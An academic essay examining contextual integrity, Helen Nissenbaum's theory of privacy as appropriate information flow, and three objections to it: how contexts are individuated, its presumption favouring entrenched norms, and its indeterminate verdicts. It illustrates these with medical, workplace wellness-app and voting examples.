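# Objections to contextual integrity: what counts as a context, bias towards established norms, and open verdicts

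## How contextual integrity reaches a verdict

Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy consists in personal information moving in ways that fit the social setting it comes from. A patient's diagnosis may properly reach a doctor, but not the patient's employer. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a law review article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, introduced the theory. Scholars have since used it to analyse legal doctrine, design computer systems and measure what people expect of the companies that hold their data. The main objections concern the procedure for getting from a description of what happened to a verdict on whether it violated privacy.

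### Privacy in public

The theory grew out of what Nissenbaum, in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), called the problem of privacy in public. Shops, credit bureaus and government offices were gathering facts that were neither intimate nor secret, such as addresses, purchases, car registrations and magazine subscriptions, and combining them in databases. Many people resented this, but they found little support in the established philosophical theories, which dealt mainly with intrusions into intimate life and intrusions by the state.

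Her example was Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM that the software firm Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in April 1990. It was to include the name, address, age, marital status, household income and buying habits of about 120 million people in the United States. After an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, the companies dropped the product in January 1991, but insisted that it would not have violated privacy. Nissenbaum was troubled that the protest had established no principle explaining why the database was wrong, and so was of little use in the next dispute. By 1998, ordinary commercial practice went far beyond anything Lotus had planned.

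Two familiar ideas about privacy give poor answers in such cases. If privacy is secrecy, a person walking down a street has already given it up, and anyone may record what anyone could see. Treating privacy as control through consent lets a company do whatever it likes with the data, as long as it publishes its terms and lets customers refuse them. The 2004 article proposed using the norms of the setting in which the information arose as the test instead. It drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that social life divides into spheres, each with its own principles for distributing goods, and that using success in one sphere to command the goods of another is a form of tyranny. Nissenbaum concluded that public surveillance breaks the norms of the spheres it draws on and is to that extent unjust.

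### Four theses and five parameters

A later article, Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), sets the theory out as four theses, each building on the one before:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. Appropriate flows conform with contextual informational norms.
3. Five parameters define these norms: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
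4. The ethical legitimacy of the norms depends on the interests of affected parties, on ethical and political values, and on the functions, purposes and values of the context.

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, not the withholding of it. On this view, a citizen who reports earnings to the tax authority gives up no privacy, because the flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum allows that a reader may accept this thesis and reject the rest, and a critic who accepts it can still press all three objections below.

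A context, in the second thesis, is a social sphere such as health care, education or family life. It consists of roles (doctor, patient), activities (examinations, treatment), norms and ends. The ends are the purposes and values that the context serves, and Nissenbaum now regards them as its defining feature. In health care they include curing disease and relieving pain. A context is different from a place. A teaching hospital, for example, belongs to both education and health care (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024, *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*). A context's informational norms govern who may share what information with whom, about whom and on what terms. Some of these norms are laws, and others are unwritten customs.

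To illustrate the parameters, suppose a patient tells a new doctor, in confidence, about an earlier diagnosis of epilepsy. The patient is both the sender and the subject, meaning the person the information is about. The doctor is the recipient, and the information type is a diagnosis. The transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may flow, is confidentiality.

In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) compares the transmission principle to a sluicegate. Consent is one such principle, and so are a warrant, a sale and a legal requirement. In her view, theories that equate privacy with control over one's own information mistake one setting of one parameter for the whole. An evaluator has to specify all five parameters, because a change in any of them can make an acceptable flow objectionable. For example, people in a street can see those who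 see them, and a video camera removes that reciprocity even if it records only what a passer-by would have noticed.

### From a flow to a verdict

Nissenbaum's 2010 book set out the procedure in nine steps. In the online glossary *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider now reduce it to five: identify the context, describe the flow, identify the norms, compare the flow with the norms and, if the comparison calls for it, evaluate the practice. In both versions, the evaluator first determines whether a flow departs from existing norms and then asks whether the departure is morally defensible.

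Suppose a doctor sells a list of patients and their diagnoses to an advertising company. Few people would dispute that the context is health care. The evaluator next identifies the entrenched norm, which is the informational norm established in that context before the new practice arrived. Looking up a statute is not enough. PrivaCI's *CI Washing Bingo*, a page on the website of the theory's research community, lists equating law with norms among the common misuses of the theory, since a law may distort the norm that people actually observe. In this case custom is clear enough, because doctors have sworn for centuries to keep their patients' conditions secret. Nissenbaum names advertisers among the parties that this norm excludes. The evaluator can then compare the sale with the norm.

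| Parameter | Entrenched norm | The sale |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Doctor | Doctor |
| Recipient | Others who treat the patient | Advertiser |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | For money, without the patient's knowledge |

The sale changes both the recipient and the transmission principle, and either change alone would make it a prima facie violation, meaning a departure from an entrenched norm that the evaluator has flagged but not yet judged. Kumar and colleagues observe that studies of how people use computers mostly stop at this comparison of flows with norms and seldom go on to the moral questions.

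Contextual integrity has a presumption in favor of entrenched norms, so a flow that breaks one counts as wrong unless a moral evaluation supports the flow. The theory allows this exception because a rule against every departure would condemn useful innovations along with harmful ones. The evaluation has three layers.

The first layer covers the interests of everyone affected. Patients risk embarrassment, discrimination and lost job prospects. The doctor earns money, the advertiser finds likely customers for a new drug, and a few patients may hear of a treatment that helps them. Many public arguments about privacy consider only these interests, and an evaluator who did the same would have to add up gains and losses that have no common measure.

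The next step is to judge the sale by ethical and political values, including fairness, autonomy and freedom. It does badly on these because the patients, who had no say in the sale, bear the risks while other people collect the money.

The last layer, which sets the theory apart from most of its rivals, concerns contextual ends. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, move from doctor to doctor or avoid medical advice, which endangers their own health and, if they have a contagious disease, other people's. So the sale damages health, which health care is meant to protect, even if the advertiser could pay every patient for the embarrassment. The presumption stands, and the verdict is that the sale violates privacy.

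In lecture slides also titled *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) defines contextual integrity twice. The first approximation requires flows to conform to entrenched norms, while the finished definition requires them to conform to legitimate norms. The three layers are supposed to take the evaluator from entrenched norms to legitimate ones.

In the glossary's terms, the doctor's sale is a breach. A comparison can also end in conformance, which ends the analysis without a moral evaluation, or in a lacuna, where no existing norm covers the flow. The evaluator takes a lacuna through the same three layers as a breach. The treatment of lacunae has changed somewhat. In a summary of the older nine steps, Zimmer (2018) counted "incomplete normative structures" as a sign that a practice might violate contextual integrity. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider reserve the term "prima facie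 violation" for breaches, consistent with Nissenbaum's acceptance in 2019 that an evaluation can go ahead without a precedent.

Evaluators therefore have no presumption to start from when no established norm covers a case, and some supply their own. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a study of AI companies that refer users to the police, starts from the principle that companies should use conversations only to provide responses. It acknowledges that this baseline is a normative choice rather than a norm observed among users.

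### Where judgement enters

Selling diagnoses is an easy case because hardly anyone would dispute the context, the norm or the balance of values, but each of these can be hard to settle in other cases. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that contexts, norms and values are difficult to identify in advance when AI agents act for people across many services at once. Small changes to the medical case create the same difficulty with little or no new technology.

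Suppose the seller is a company that makes fitness trackers. It infers from its customers' heart rates and habits that some of them have heart disease, and it sells their names to the same advertiser. If this flow belongs to health care, the norm of confidentiality applies and the sale is a breach. If it belongs to commerce, the company may be doing what shops commonly do with customer data, and the evaluator might find that the flow conforms to the norms and stop there. Describing the flow more carefully will not settle which context applies, because the description has to give the subject a role, and choosing "patient" or "customer" already assumes a context.

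Kumar and colleagues illustrate the procedure with interviews of 54 people about fitness tracking. They accept that an analyst may find one context, several distinct ones or several that overlap. Health care and employment overlap in the United States, for example, because most Americans get their health insurance through an employer, but they may not overlap in this way elsewhere. The objection from individuation is that contexts are not distinct enough to determine which one a flow belongs to, and therefore which norms should apply to it.

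The entrenched norm may also deserve less trust than medical confidentiality does. Suppose doctors in a town have always told a husband his wife's diagnosis before telling her. A doctor who follows this custom conforms to the norm, and under the glossary's scheme the analysis ends there. A doctor who starts telling only the wife commits a prima facie violation and has to justify it. The moral evaluation would very probably clear the second doctor, but under this scheme the first doctor's conduct is never evaluated. The 2025 slides also allow an evaluation when a norm is contested, but someone must first contest it. Nissenbaum defends the presumption in favour of entrenched norms by arguing that they usually reflect a settled accommodation of many interests. Her critics object that the presumption protects unjust norms simply because they are old.

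Reaching a verdict also requires weighing competing effects. If the doctor reports the diagnoses to public health officials instead of selling them, the recipient has again changed, and some patients would rather nobody knew. Nissenbaum thinks the theory may support overriding their wishes here, because officials who can pool the reports can trace a hazard and contain a disease, which serves the ends of health care. But the argument against selling to the advertiser also has some force here, because patients who expect a report may stay away from the doctor, and the disease will then spread unseen. Which effect is larger is partly a question of fact.

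Nissenbaum acknowledges that people disagree about the ends of a context. In health care, for example, they disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, or long individual lives more than the average health of a population. In her 2015 article, she expects contextual ends to settle conflicts between general values, so that freedom takes priority in some contexts and security in others. But they can do this only where people agree on what the ends are and how to rank them.

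The objection from indeterminacy is that the moral evaluation in contextual integrity leaves the verdict open, so two careful people can apply it to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. This objection matters a good deal because Nissenbaum (2007) offered the theory as guidance for real conflicts that many philosophical theories leave to "a free-for-all of preferences".

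## Can contexts be told apart?

Suppose an employer gives its staff a free wellness app that records how long they sleep. Every week, the company that runs the app sends each person's name and sleep figures to the employer's personnel department. The staff agreed to this when they accepted the app's terms. To judge whether the practice violates privacy, an evaluator must first decide whether it belongs to health care, employment or commerce, because each has its own norms.

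The individuation objection is that nobody can make this choice in a principled way. Critics who raise it tend to conflate four questions: what kind of thing a context is, where one context ends, which context a particular flow belongs to, and who decides. Answering one does not answer the others. A nurse who updates a hospital chart is clearly working in health care, even if nobody can say whether health care includes gyms. Similarly, courts regularly decide whether someone is an employee without a philosophical theory of employment. Even if a legislature defined health care precisely, people who disagreed about what the app was for would still argue about whether the definition covered it.

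### One flow under three descriptions

According to Nissenbaum, an evaluator should describe people by the roles they act in, such as patient or customer, and describe information in the terms of the context, such as symptoms or grades. The evaluator would therefore describe the weekly sleep report differently in each context.

| | Health care | Employment | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Employee | Customer |
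| Sender | Provider of care | Employer's contractor | Seller of a service |
| Recipient | Outsider to the treatment | Personnel department | Business client |
| Information type | Symptom | Fitness for work | Usage data |
| Transmission principle | Under an app's terms, outside medical confidence | As part of a workplace programme | Under agreed terms |
| Entrenched norm | Only those who treat the patient may know | The employer may know what bears on the job | The seller may share what the terms allow |
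| Result | Breach | Breach for most jobs | Conformance |

If the context is health care, the report is a breach for much the same reasons as the doctor's sale of diagnoses. The personnel department does not treat patients, and clicking through an app's terms is a poor substitute for medical confidentiality.

The answer is less clear for employment. Employers usually learn that a clerk was off sick on Tuesday but not how the clerk slept on Monday, so for office staff the report departs from the norm. But a haulage firm has to know whether its drivers are rested, so the same report might be close to what everyone expects there.

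If the context is commerce, the report may conform to its norms, as the fitness-tracker company's sale of names might, because companies commonly share data about their users as their terms allow. This reading leaves out what the employees stand to lose. For an office worker, the report conforms only if the context is commerce, whereas for a driver it fails to conform only if the context is health care.

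What the employer has to prove also depends on whether the context is health care or employment. If it is health care, the employer would have to show that sending the figures promotes health, even though staff may stop using the tracker if they know that the personnel department will see them. If it is employment, the employer could argue that exhausted people do poor or dangerous work, and the evaluator would have to weigh that against fairness to staff with insomnia or small children.

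### What kind of thing a context is

Nissenbaum answers that a context is a social sphere. Besides Walzer, she draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the American philosopher John Searle, but she does not commit herself to any of their theories. The theories differ in their labels and logic, and she adopts only the idea they share, that society consists of distinct domains. She also does not fix a list of contexts, since they may vary between societies and centuries.

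This restraint is reasonable, because a theory of privacy that depended on Bourdieu's sociology would fail if that sociology did. But agreeing that society has domains does not tell an evaluator of the wellness app how to count them, and the three thinkers would probably have the evaluator look at different things. Walzer's spheres centre on goods whose meaning people share, so he would ask what the sleep data mean to the people concerned, and health seems a natural answer. Bourdieu's fields are arenas in which people compete for position, which draws attention to what employers, insurers and doctors each gain by claiming authority over tired workers. For Searle, institutions exist because people collectively accept that something counts as having a certain status, and the plainest status here is the one that an employment contract confers.

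Computer scientists often use the word "context" in other ways. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) cites a survey by Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum (2017), which found that computer scientists who discussed the theory understood it to varying degrees. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Criado and Such, 2015) defines a context, for its software, as a set of users who interact on a network, without specifying a purpose. In research on computers that respond to their surroundings, one definition from 1994 equates context with location and the identity of nearby people and objects. Under that definition, the context of the sleep data would be a bedroom.

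Kumar and colleagues add that "context" can also mean a platform, an industry or a business model. This ambiguity became a policy matter after the White House endorsed "respect for context" in 2012, as Nissenbaum discussed in 2015. Such confusion can be corrected. If a critic finds someone treating Facebook as a context, the theory's defenders can agree that this is a misuse of the theory.

The computer scientist Paul Dourish raised a deeper difficulty in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004). He identified four assumptions behind engineers' use of the word: that context is information a system can encode, that designers can specify in advance what counts as context, that this stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity going on inside it. Dourish rejects all four. He argues that things are context only in relation to some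 activity, that what is relevant shifts as the activity proceeds, and that people have to settle it afresh on each occasion. Context, he writes, is "something that people do". When two people are talking about a book, for example, their location is background until one of them remarks that it is too public.

Dourish's argument threatens Nissenbaum's theory, although he was not writing about it. An evaluator needs norms that existed before the information flow, and if people work out the context only as they go along, there may be no such norms. Suppose an employee tells her manager over coffee that she barely slept. Between friends, this is small talk. If the manager then asks whether she should be driving to see a client that afternoon, her remark becomes a work matter, and she may wish she had kept quiet.

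Nissenbaum and Dourish disagree less than they appear to. Nissenbaum also denies that contexts are containers, since roles, activities and purposes make up a context and do not merely take place in one. Dourish grants that people draw on shared, common-sense understandings of the social world to work out what situation they are in. One can keep both ideas by separating the sphere from the situation. Employment and friendship are spheres, long-standing patterns whose norms existed before the manager and the employee met for coffee. The two use these patterns to settle what sort of conversation they are having.

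The wellness app fits Dourish's account badly because he requires the parties to an interaction to recognise its context mutually, and the employees are asleep during this one. This also makes the evaluator's problem worse. The employees may think of the tracker as part of looking after themselves, while the personnel department thinks of it as staffing information, and they never discuss it, so they don't find out that their views differ.

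### Where one context ends

Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that ends are the essence of a context. If so, they suggest a way to draw borders. Health care, for example, would extend as far as the activities that serve its ends. But she also observes that the ends are frequently the most contested part of a context, so at least some of that dispute will carry over to borders drawn this way.

How much a disagreement about a context's ends affects its border depends on what people disagree about. Two doctors who agree that health care aims at both prevention and cure, but disagree about which matters more, can still draw the same border. A disagreement about whether something is an end of health care at all moves the border. Someone who thinks health care exists to treat illness will exclude an app for healthy office workers, while someone who thinks it also aims at prevention will probably include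 it. Nissenbaum mentions a similar disagreement about whether equity is a value of health care at all.

People also have mixed purposes. Kumar and colleagues quote Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, explaining that it built a programme for organisations such as employers and health plans because digital tools are "key to driving down rates of disease and costs". The same data therefore serve both a goal of health care, less disease, and a goal of business, lower costs. One person whose interview they analysed would share fitness data with an insurer in return for something like a $250 gift card, which makes the exchange look more like a sale than care.

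A formal definition does not remove the difficulty. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, define a context as five sets: purposes, roles, information attributes, norms and transmission principles. They stress that every context has several purposes, which in health care may include keeping people healthy, finding new treatments and training medical staff.

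If two contexts are the same only when all these sets are the same, the definition separates contexts too readily. Health care would become a different context whenever doctors adopted a new norm about video appointments. To avoid this, one has to specify which differences matter. Benthall and Cummings, who wanted a definition they could use to combine the theory with a mathematical method of adding noise to data, do not address that question. Their list of health care roles already includes insurance carriers, and their information attributes include payment codes. In a country where employers buy much of the insurance, it is hard to say why employers should not be on the list of roles too.

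One proposed repair starts from goods instead of ends. Walzer organised his spheres around goods such as health, education and security, whose meaning people work out together. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished the goods internal to a practice from external goods such as money, power and prestige. A chess player can win money by cheating, but she must play well to get what is valuable in chess itself. People compete for external goods because one person's gain leaves less for others, whereas many people can share an internal good. A blog post published by the London School of Economics recommends starting discussions of privacy from "substantial goods", partly because these give a standard separate from economic imperatives.

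This helps with the wellness app, because health is a good that medicine exists to realise, whereas a lower insurance bill is an external good. The wish to make or save money therefore cannot by itself mark out a sphere whose norms would permit the report. That removes the commercial column from the table, or at least gives it less weight. For office staff, it was the only column under which the report was acceptable.

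Appealing to internal goods works better for ruling out bad reasons than for locating borders, such as the one between health care and employment. Nursing has internal goods, and perhaps driving a lorry well does too, but the main thing nurses and drivers have in common as employees is that they earn a wage. An evaluator who followed MacIntyre would have to divide employment into many practices, each with its own answer to what an employer should know. People also disagree about goods, much as they do about ends, and the LSE post acknowledges that such discussions "may be difficult and even uneasy".

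### Which context a flow belongs to

Even if everyone agreed where one context ends and another begins, someone would still have to decide which context each flow belongs to. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in their worked example by choosing the context in advance. They mention that fitness tracker data may reach employers, but to keep the example manageable they consider only health care, with doctors and insurers as recipients. There they find a fairly stable norm that patients choose to tell their doctors about exercise and sleep when the doctors need to know. They conclude that tracker data should not flow automatically to insurers. One interviewee objected to an insurer discriminating "based on how much sleep I get". The wellness app's employer could accept all of this and reply that it is not in health care.

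Their general advice is to look for overlaps among information types, activities and purposes. For the wellness app, these do not overlap. Sleep data is health information, while monitoring staff is a workplace activity. The employer's stated purpose stands unless someone can show that the real one is different.

Criado and Such's software warns users of social networks before they send a message that is out of place, so it needs a rule for identifying the message's context. It picks the context that contains the most people who receive the message or are tagged in it. In their example, Alice tells Mary, who is both her best friend and a workmate, that Alice, Bob and Charlie will attend a training event. The software treats the message as work because Mary, Bob and Charlie all belong to the work context and only Mary belongs to the context of friends. If Alice writes to Mary and tags nobody,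 the two contexts tie, and the software judges the message by the context where its topic is less acceptable.

Membership of a group is a poor guide to the purpose of a flow of information. If membership decided the context, the sleep report would belong to employment, because the employees and the personnel officers all work for the same firm. So would an employee's test for a sexually transmitted disease if a company doctor sent it to the personnel department.

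The tie-breaker is more promising because an evaluator can use it without knowing the right context. The evaluator applies the strictest norm from among the contexts that plausibly apply to the flow. For the wellness app this would be medical confidentiality, and the report would be a breach for both clerks and drivers. But the strictest norm is not always the safe choice in a theory that equates privacy with appropriate flow. Benthall and Cummings point out that patients who were unable to tell their doctors about their health would also suffer a privacy violation. Similarly, a haulage firm that could learn nothing about its drivers' rest would lack information it ought to have, putting other road users at risk.

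### Overlap and nesting

Perhaps the evaluator should not choose a single context, because the flow belongs to more than one. Kumar and colleagues list how to handle overlapping contexts among the theory's open questions.

The fullest exchange on the subject began with *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), in which the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill extended the theory from privacy to the effects of technology on everything that people value. Social media affect friendship, the workplace and public debate all at once, and O'Neill advised evaluators to consider the norms of each. In one reply, *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), van de Poel objects that social media blur the distinctions between spheres, so people no longer know which norms to apply and can't find out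 by looking up the existing norms and the ends they serve. Van de Poel thinks that people may need new norms, and that they also have to ask whether they want technology to blur the spheres.

The wellness app can blur spheres in the same way. An employee who opens it might find breathing exercises, a step-counting contest between departments and a discount on her insurance premium. Listing the norms of health care and of employment does not settle which she should follow when they conflict. It also leaves out the possibility that mixing the spheres is itself the problem.

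O'Neill answered in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023) that smaller contexts sit inside larger ones, and that it can be useful to treat a whole society as a context. In her generalised theory, a context has integrity to the extent that its practices and norms advance the shared ends of the people in it. If the blurring of two smaller contexts undermines shared ends, an evaluator may infer a violation at the level of the society that contains both. She also asks evaluators to consider norms that hold across contexts.

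This move at least lets an evaluator state the complaint against blurring contexts. The evaluator may only need to argue that people live better in a society where a bad night's sleep doesn't affect their next promotion, and that the app gradually weakens this separation, whether or not it breaks a norm of health care or employment. The complaint is close to Walzer's objection to tyranny.

But the evaluator still has to know what the society's shared ends are, and people find these harder to agree on than the ends of health care. Nearly everyone accepts that medicine should cure disease, but voters disagree about whether a society should prefer safer roads and cheaper insurance to more privacy in the bedroom. Van de Poel doubts that shared ends can serve as the standard for evaluation. He finds O'Neill's use of "ends" for all of a person's evaluative attitudes too broad and vague, especially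 since some attitudes are mistaken. The last step of O'Neill's procedure also allows the evaluator to reject the society's ends and appeal to other ethical considerations, so at the top level the verdict depends on the evaluator's own ends.

Nesting also doesn't help when contexts overlap. Everything in surgery is also in health care, but health care and employment overlap without either containing the other. To settle a conflict between them at a higher level, the evaluator needs a context that contains both. Often the only candidate is society as a whole, so the hardest disputes move to the level at which people agree least. If the employer is in Ohio and the app company is in Dublin, it is unclear even which society applies.

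In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a brief progress report, the computer scientist Michael Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2019) describe a formal model of context. Some values in the model can come from a "global context", so that it can represent ethical theories based on duties. Fixing a few duties in the global context would let evaluators avoid some arguments about ends, though they would then have to agree on the duties. In a later report under the same title, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2022) say they have explored ways contexts can overlap.

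Occupational medicine suggests a different solution. Doctors who examine workers for an employer commonly report whether someone is fit for the job, perhaps with restrictions, but not the diagnosis. Health care and employment overlap here, and people have given the overlap its own roles and norm. A similar norm would suit the wellness app. A haulage firm's personnel department needs to know at most that a driver should not take tonight's shift, not how many hours he slept on Thursday. This supports van de Poel's suggestion that blurred spheres may need new norms. An evaluator could not have derived the norm from medicine or employment alone, and would have had to wait for doctors, workers and employers to develop it.

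### Who decides

In an otherwise admiring review in 2011, the legal scholar Michael Birnhack centred his criticism of the theory on its need for judgement. In a passage that Diamantis quotes, Birnhack calls the theory's procedure "seemingly neutral" and says that many of its stages require normative judgements, which depend on "the eyes of the beholder". Identifying the wellness app's context requires such a judgement, although this stage can look more factual because it comes before any talk of values. An evaluator who has filled in the top row of the table has already gone some way towards a verdict.

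The choice need not be arbitrary. A judge who classifies a courier as an employee also makes a decision with large consequences, but can give reasons that others may examine and reject. With the wellness app, however, the first person to classify the flow usually has an interest in the answer. The employer chose the word "wellness", which suggests health without promising confidentiality, and the app company wrote terms that describe the staff as users. In a report on the theory's 2025 symposium, PrivaCI calls the role of power in contextual integrity "under-theorized" and gives platform control as one example.

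Specifying who decides can partly make up for vagueness elsewhere. A regulator with authority to classify workplace apps could give everyone a definite rule without settling what a context is. But people would then follow the rule because of the regulator's authority, and could still disagree about which context the app really belonged to.

### Clear cases and vague borders

The best defence against the objection is that a distinction can be useful without a sharp border. A doctor who sells diagnoses to an advertiser clearly breaks a norm of health care, even if nobody can say exactly where health care ends. Nissenbaum's example of a priest who divulges a confession is equally clear. In such cases the theory also gives a general reason why the practice is wrong, which the Lotus protesters lacked.

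The defence also extends to some borderline cases. An evaluator who is unsure of the context can try every reasonable candidate and see whether the verdict changes. Some philosophers treat vague words this way, counting a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Suppose the employer pinned everyone's sleep figures to the office noticeboard. This would breach the norms of health care and employment, and few customers would accept it from a shop. Since the verdict is the same in every candidate context, the evaluator does not have to choose among them.

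The weekly report to personnel is harder to judge. For office staff, it violates the norms of both health care and employment, so the verdict is firm if the evaluator can exclude commerce. Nissenbaum gives a reason to exclude commerce in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), where she warns against conceiving of the internet as a mainly commercial enterprise. MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods supports the same conclusion. For drivers, the norms of health care and employment lead to different verdicts, and either context is a reasonable choice, so the evaluator has no verdict until someone picks one.

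The more flows there are like the drivers' data, the more the defence concedes. Borderline cases are harder to ignore with contexts than with most vague concepts, because Nissenbaum designed the theory to respond to rapidly changing technical practices, and many of those practices carry information from one sphere into another. Doubts about the context also matter more than usual, because a small disagreement about where health care stops can determine whether anyone examines the practice at all.

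An evaluator could reduce that drawback by going on to the moral evaluation whenever one context yields conformance but another plausible context yields a breach. This would be a sensible amendment, but it would give up some of the theory's appeal, which lay partly in letting established norms settle most questions before anyone had to argue about values. Under the amendment, the drivers' case would depend entirely on weighing interests, values and ends, with no presumption on either side.

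## Does favouring established norms protect injustice?

The evaluator had no presumption to apply to the drivers' sleep data because nobody could say which context the data belonged to. When the context is clear, the evaluator starts with a presumption in favour of entrenched norms. Critics call this conservative, and Nissenbaum partly agrees. In her 2010 book, excerpted online by the American university networking consortium Internet2, she writes that without its moral evaluation the theory is "inherently conservative".

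The word "conservative" covers three separate charges. The first is that an unjust norm escapes scrutiny as long as everyone follows it. The second is that a just reform counts as a suspected wrong, so the burden of proof falls on the reformer and not on defenders of the old norm. The third is that once a form of surveillance has become normal, it no longer departs from the established norm, so the evaluator can no longer call it a loss of privacy.

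### The case for the presumption

In 2019, Nissenbaum traced the presumption in favour of established norms to her choice to test information flows for appropriateness rather than correctness or excellence. An appropriate flow is a compromise that people with different interests have learned to live with, and it need not be anyone's ideal. A newcomer who upsets the flow reopens that compromise, often without consulting everyone who depends on it.

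People may also fail to see what a norm does for them. Nissenbaum's 2010 book gives the example of voting, where attempts to improve elections with new technology showed how delicately the old practices had balanced secrecy, accuracy and protection from coercion. Suppose a city gives every voter a printed receipt showing how she voted, so that she can check the count. Although only she gets the receipt, she can use it to prove her choice to her landlord, who can then buy her vote or threaten to evict her over it. Sending voters home without any record had protected them from this, though most of them had probably never thought about it.

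O'Neill generalised the point in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, which calls the resulting attitude "principled presumptive conservatism". She relied on a parable by the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in which a reformer finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would not let him until he could explain why someone had put it there. In the passage that van de Poel quotes, O'Neill advises caution about changing any part of normative life that people do not understand well, because it may have survived by serving ends they share.

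A further problem with information is that disclosures are hard to reverse. The city can withdraw its receipts after one bad election, but nobody can make an advertiser forget a diagnosis. People also rely on the norms of the day when they disclose information. A patient who described her symptoms in confidence can fairly complain if the terms later change, even if the new terms would have been fair to someone who knew about them in advance.

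The presumption can also help the weak against the strong. Companies and governments introduce many of the new flows, and Nissenbaum wrote in 2010 that information is "a more effective tool in the hands of the strong". Under the presumption, Lotus and Equifax would have had to show that Lotus's database was worth having; otherwise the people listed in it would have had to show that it harmed them. Critics who say that the presumption favours the powerful therefore need to specify which powerful people they mean, because it helps those who gain from old norms but hinders those who would gain from new ones.

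### Injustice that nobody flags

The town doctors who tell a husband his wife's diagnosis before they tell her follow an unjust norm that escapes scrutiny. The 2025 lecture slides put a plus sign next to "yes" in the check for conformance, so a doctor who tells the husband first gets the plus.

Yet the theory's finished definition refers to legitimate norms, and a norm that gives a husband control over his wife's medical information would almost certainly fail the moral evaluation. Under that definition, the doctor violates the wife's privacy whether or not anyone notices. The charge is therefore less damaging than it first appears, because the theory's account of what privacy is can still be right. But people who apply the theory need the procedure to find out which norms are legitimate, and the procedure doesn't prompt them to evaluate this one.

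The harm done by informational norms is also unusually hard to notice. Someone who pays an unfair tax at least knows about it, but a wife who is never told her diagnosis may not know that there was anything to tell, so she does not complain and nobody contests the norm.

A norm can be fair to most people and still badly harm a few. In slides for a talk, Nissenbaum (2013) gave parents' close monitoring of their children's academic performance as an example of an informational norm. This monitoring is harmless or helpful for most pupils, but it is dangerous for a girl whose father beats her when she gets bad marks. A school that sends him her marks still conforms to the norm.

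McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, argue that privacy theories built on norms tend to overlook vulnerable groups. They define these as groups whose members are more likely to suffer privacy violations and whose safety and wellbeing suffer disproportionately when violations occur. Their examples include immigrants, people with HIV and survivors of domestic abuse. They argue that members of a community do not all have an equal part in making its norms, so the norms tend to suit those who are most free to participate. For example, the norm of using real names on social networks does little harm to most users, but some people from minorities or with low incomes risk losing opportunities, and they censor themselves or stay away.

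Their main evidence comes from two interview studies of open collaboration projects such as Wikipedia. One dealt with contributors who said they had privacy concerns. A medical student had stopped adding information about women's health because she didn't want the pushback. A software developer hid his location because he believed some people objected to his program on political grounds. A contributor from Iran, who feared attracting attention there, asked friends from elsewhere to post anything that might look political.

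In the other study, researchers interviewed the organisations that provide the tools for such projects. The organisations valued anonymous posting largely because it let newcomers start contributing easily. The researchers then analysed public mailing lists of the English Wikipedia and found that the worries of vulnerable contributors seldom came up when the community discussed anonymity.

Interviews with people who already have privacy concerns cannot show how common those concerns are. The mailing lists are a bigger problem for contextual integrity, because it relies on norms, and a community's own discussions are an obvious place to look for them. An evaluator who looked there would have found a fairly consistent view of anonymity that left out the people with the most to lose, who had kept quiet for the same reasons they wanted privacy.

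This counts less clearly against contextual integrity as a whole. McDonald and Forte are concerned with how researchers in human-computer interaction use norms as a standard, and Kumar and colleagues confirm that these researchers mostly skip the moral evaluation. Anyone who carried it out would have to consider the medical student, because the nine-step version covers effects on "power structures", justice and social hierarchy. But if Wikipedia's contributors were following the norms that their community had discussed, there would have been no breach to evaluate.

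### Walzer and shared meanings

McDonald and Forte trace this weakness to Walzer. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argued that the shared meaning of a good determines how to distribute it justly. If people understand medicine as care for the sick, it should go to the sick, whether or not they are rich. This ties a critic's standard to what the society already believes. Walzer accepted that even a caste society could meet internal standards of justice if its members really shared the beliefs behind it.

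The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked Walzer's method in *The New York Review of Books* in 1983. He argued that it gives no answer when people disagree about the meaning of a good, as Americans did about whether medical care should depend on need or on ability to pay. He thought agreement would not solve the problem either, because people appeal to justice to criticise their practices, and a theory that merely reflects those practices cannot help them do so.

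Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher, turned the criticism into a dilemma in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1986. A critic who infers a community's values from its practices will find that the practices live up to them. If she identifies the values without relying on the practices, she needs other evidence that they are the community's values and not just her own.

An evaluator in the doctors' town faces the same dilemma. If she infers the purpose of health care from what the doctors do, she may conclude that medicine there serves families headed by husbands, and that telling the husband first serves that purpose well. If she says that medicine exists to serve the patient, the doctors can ask where she learned that, since nobody in the town practises medicine that way.

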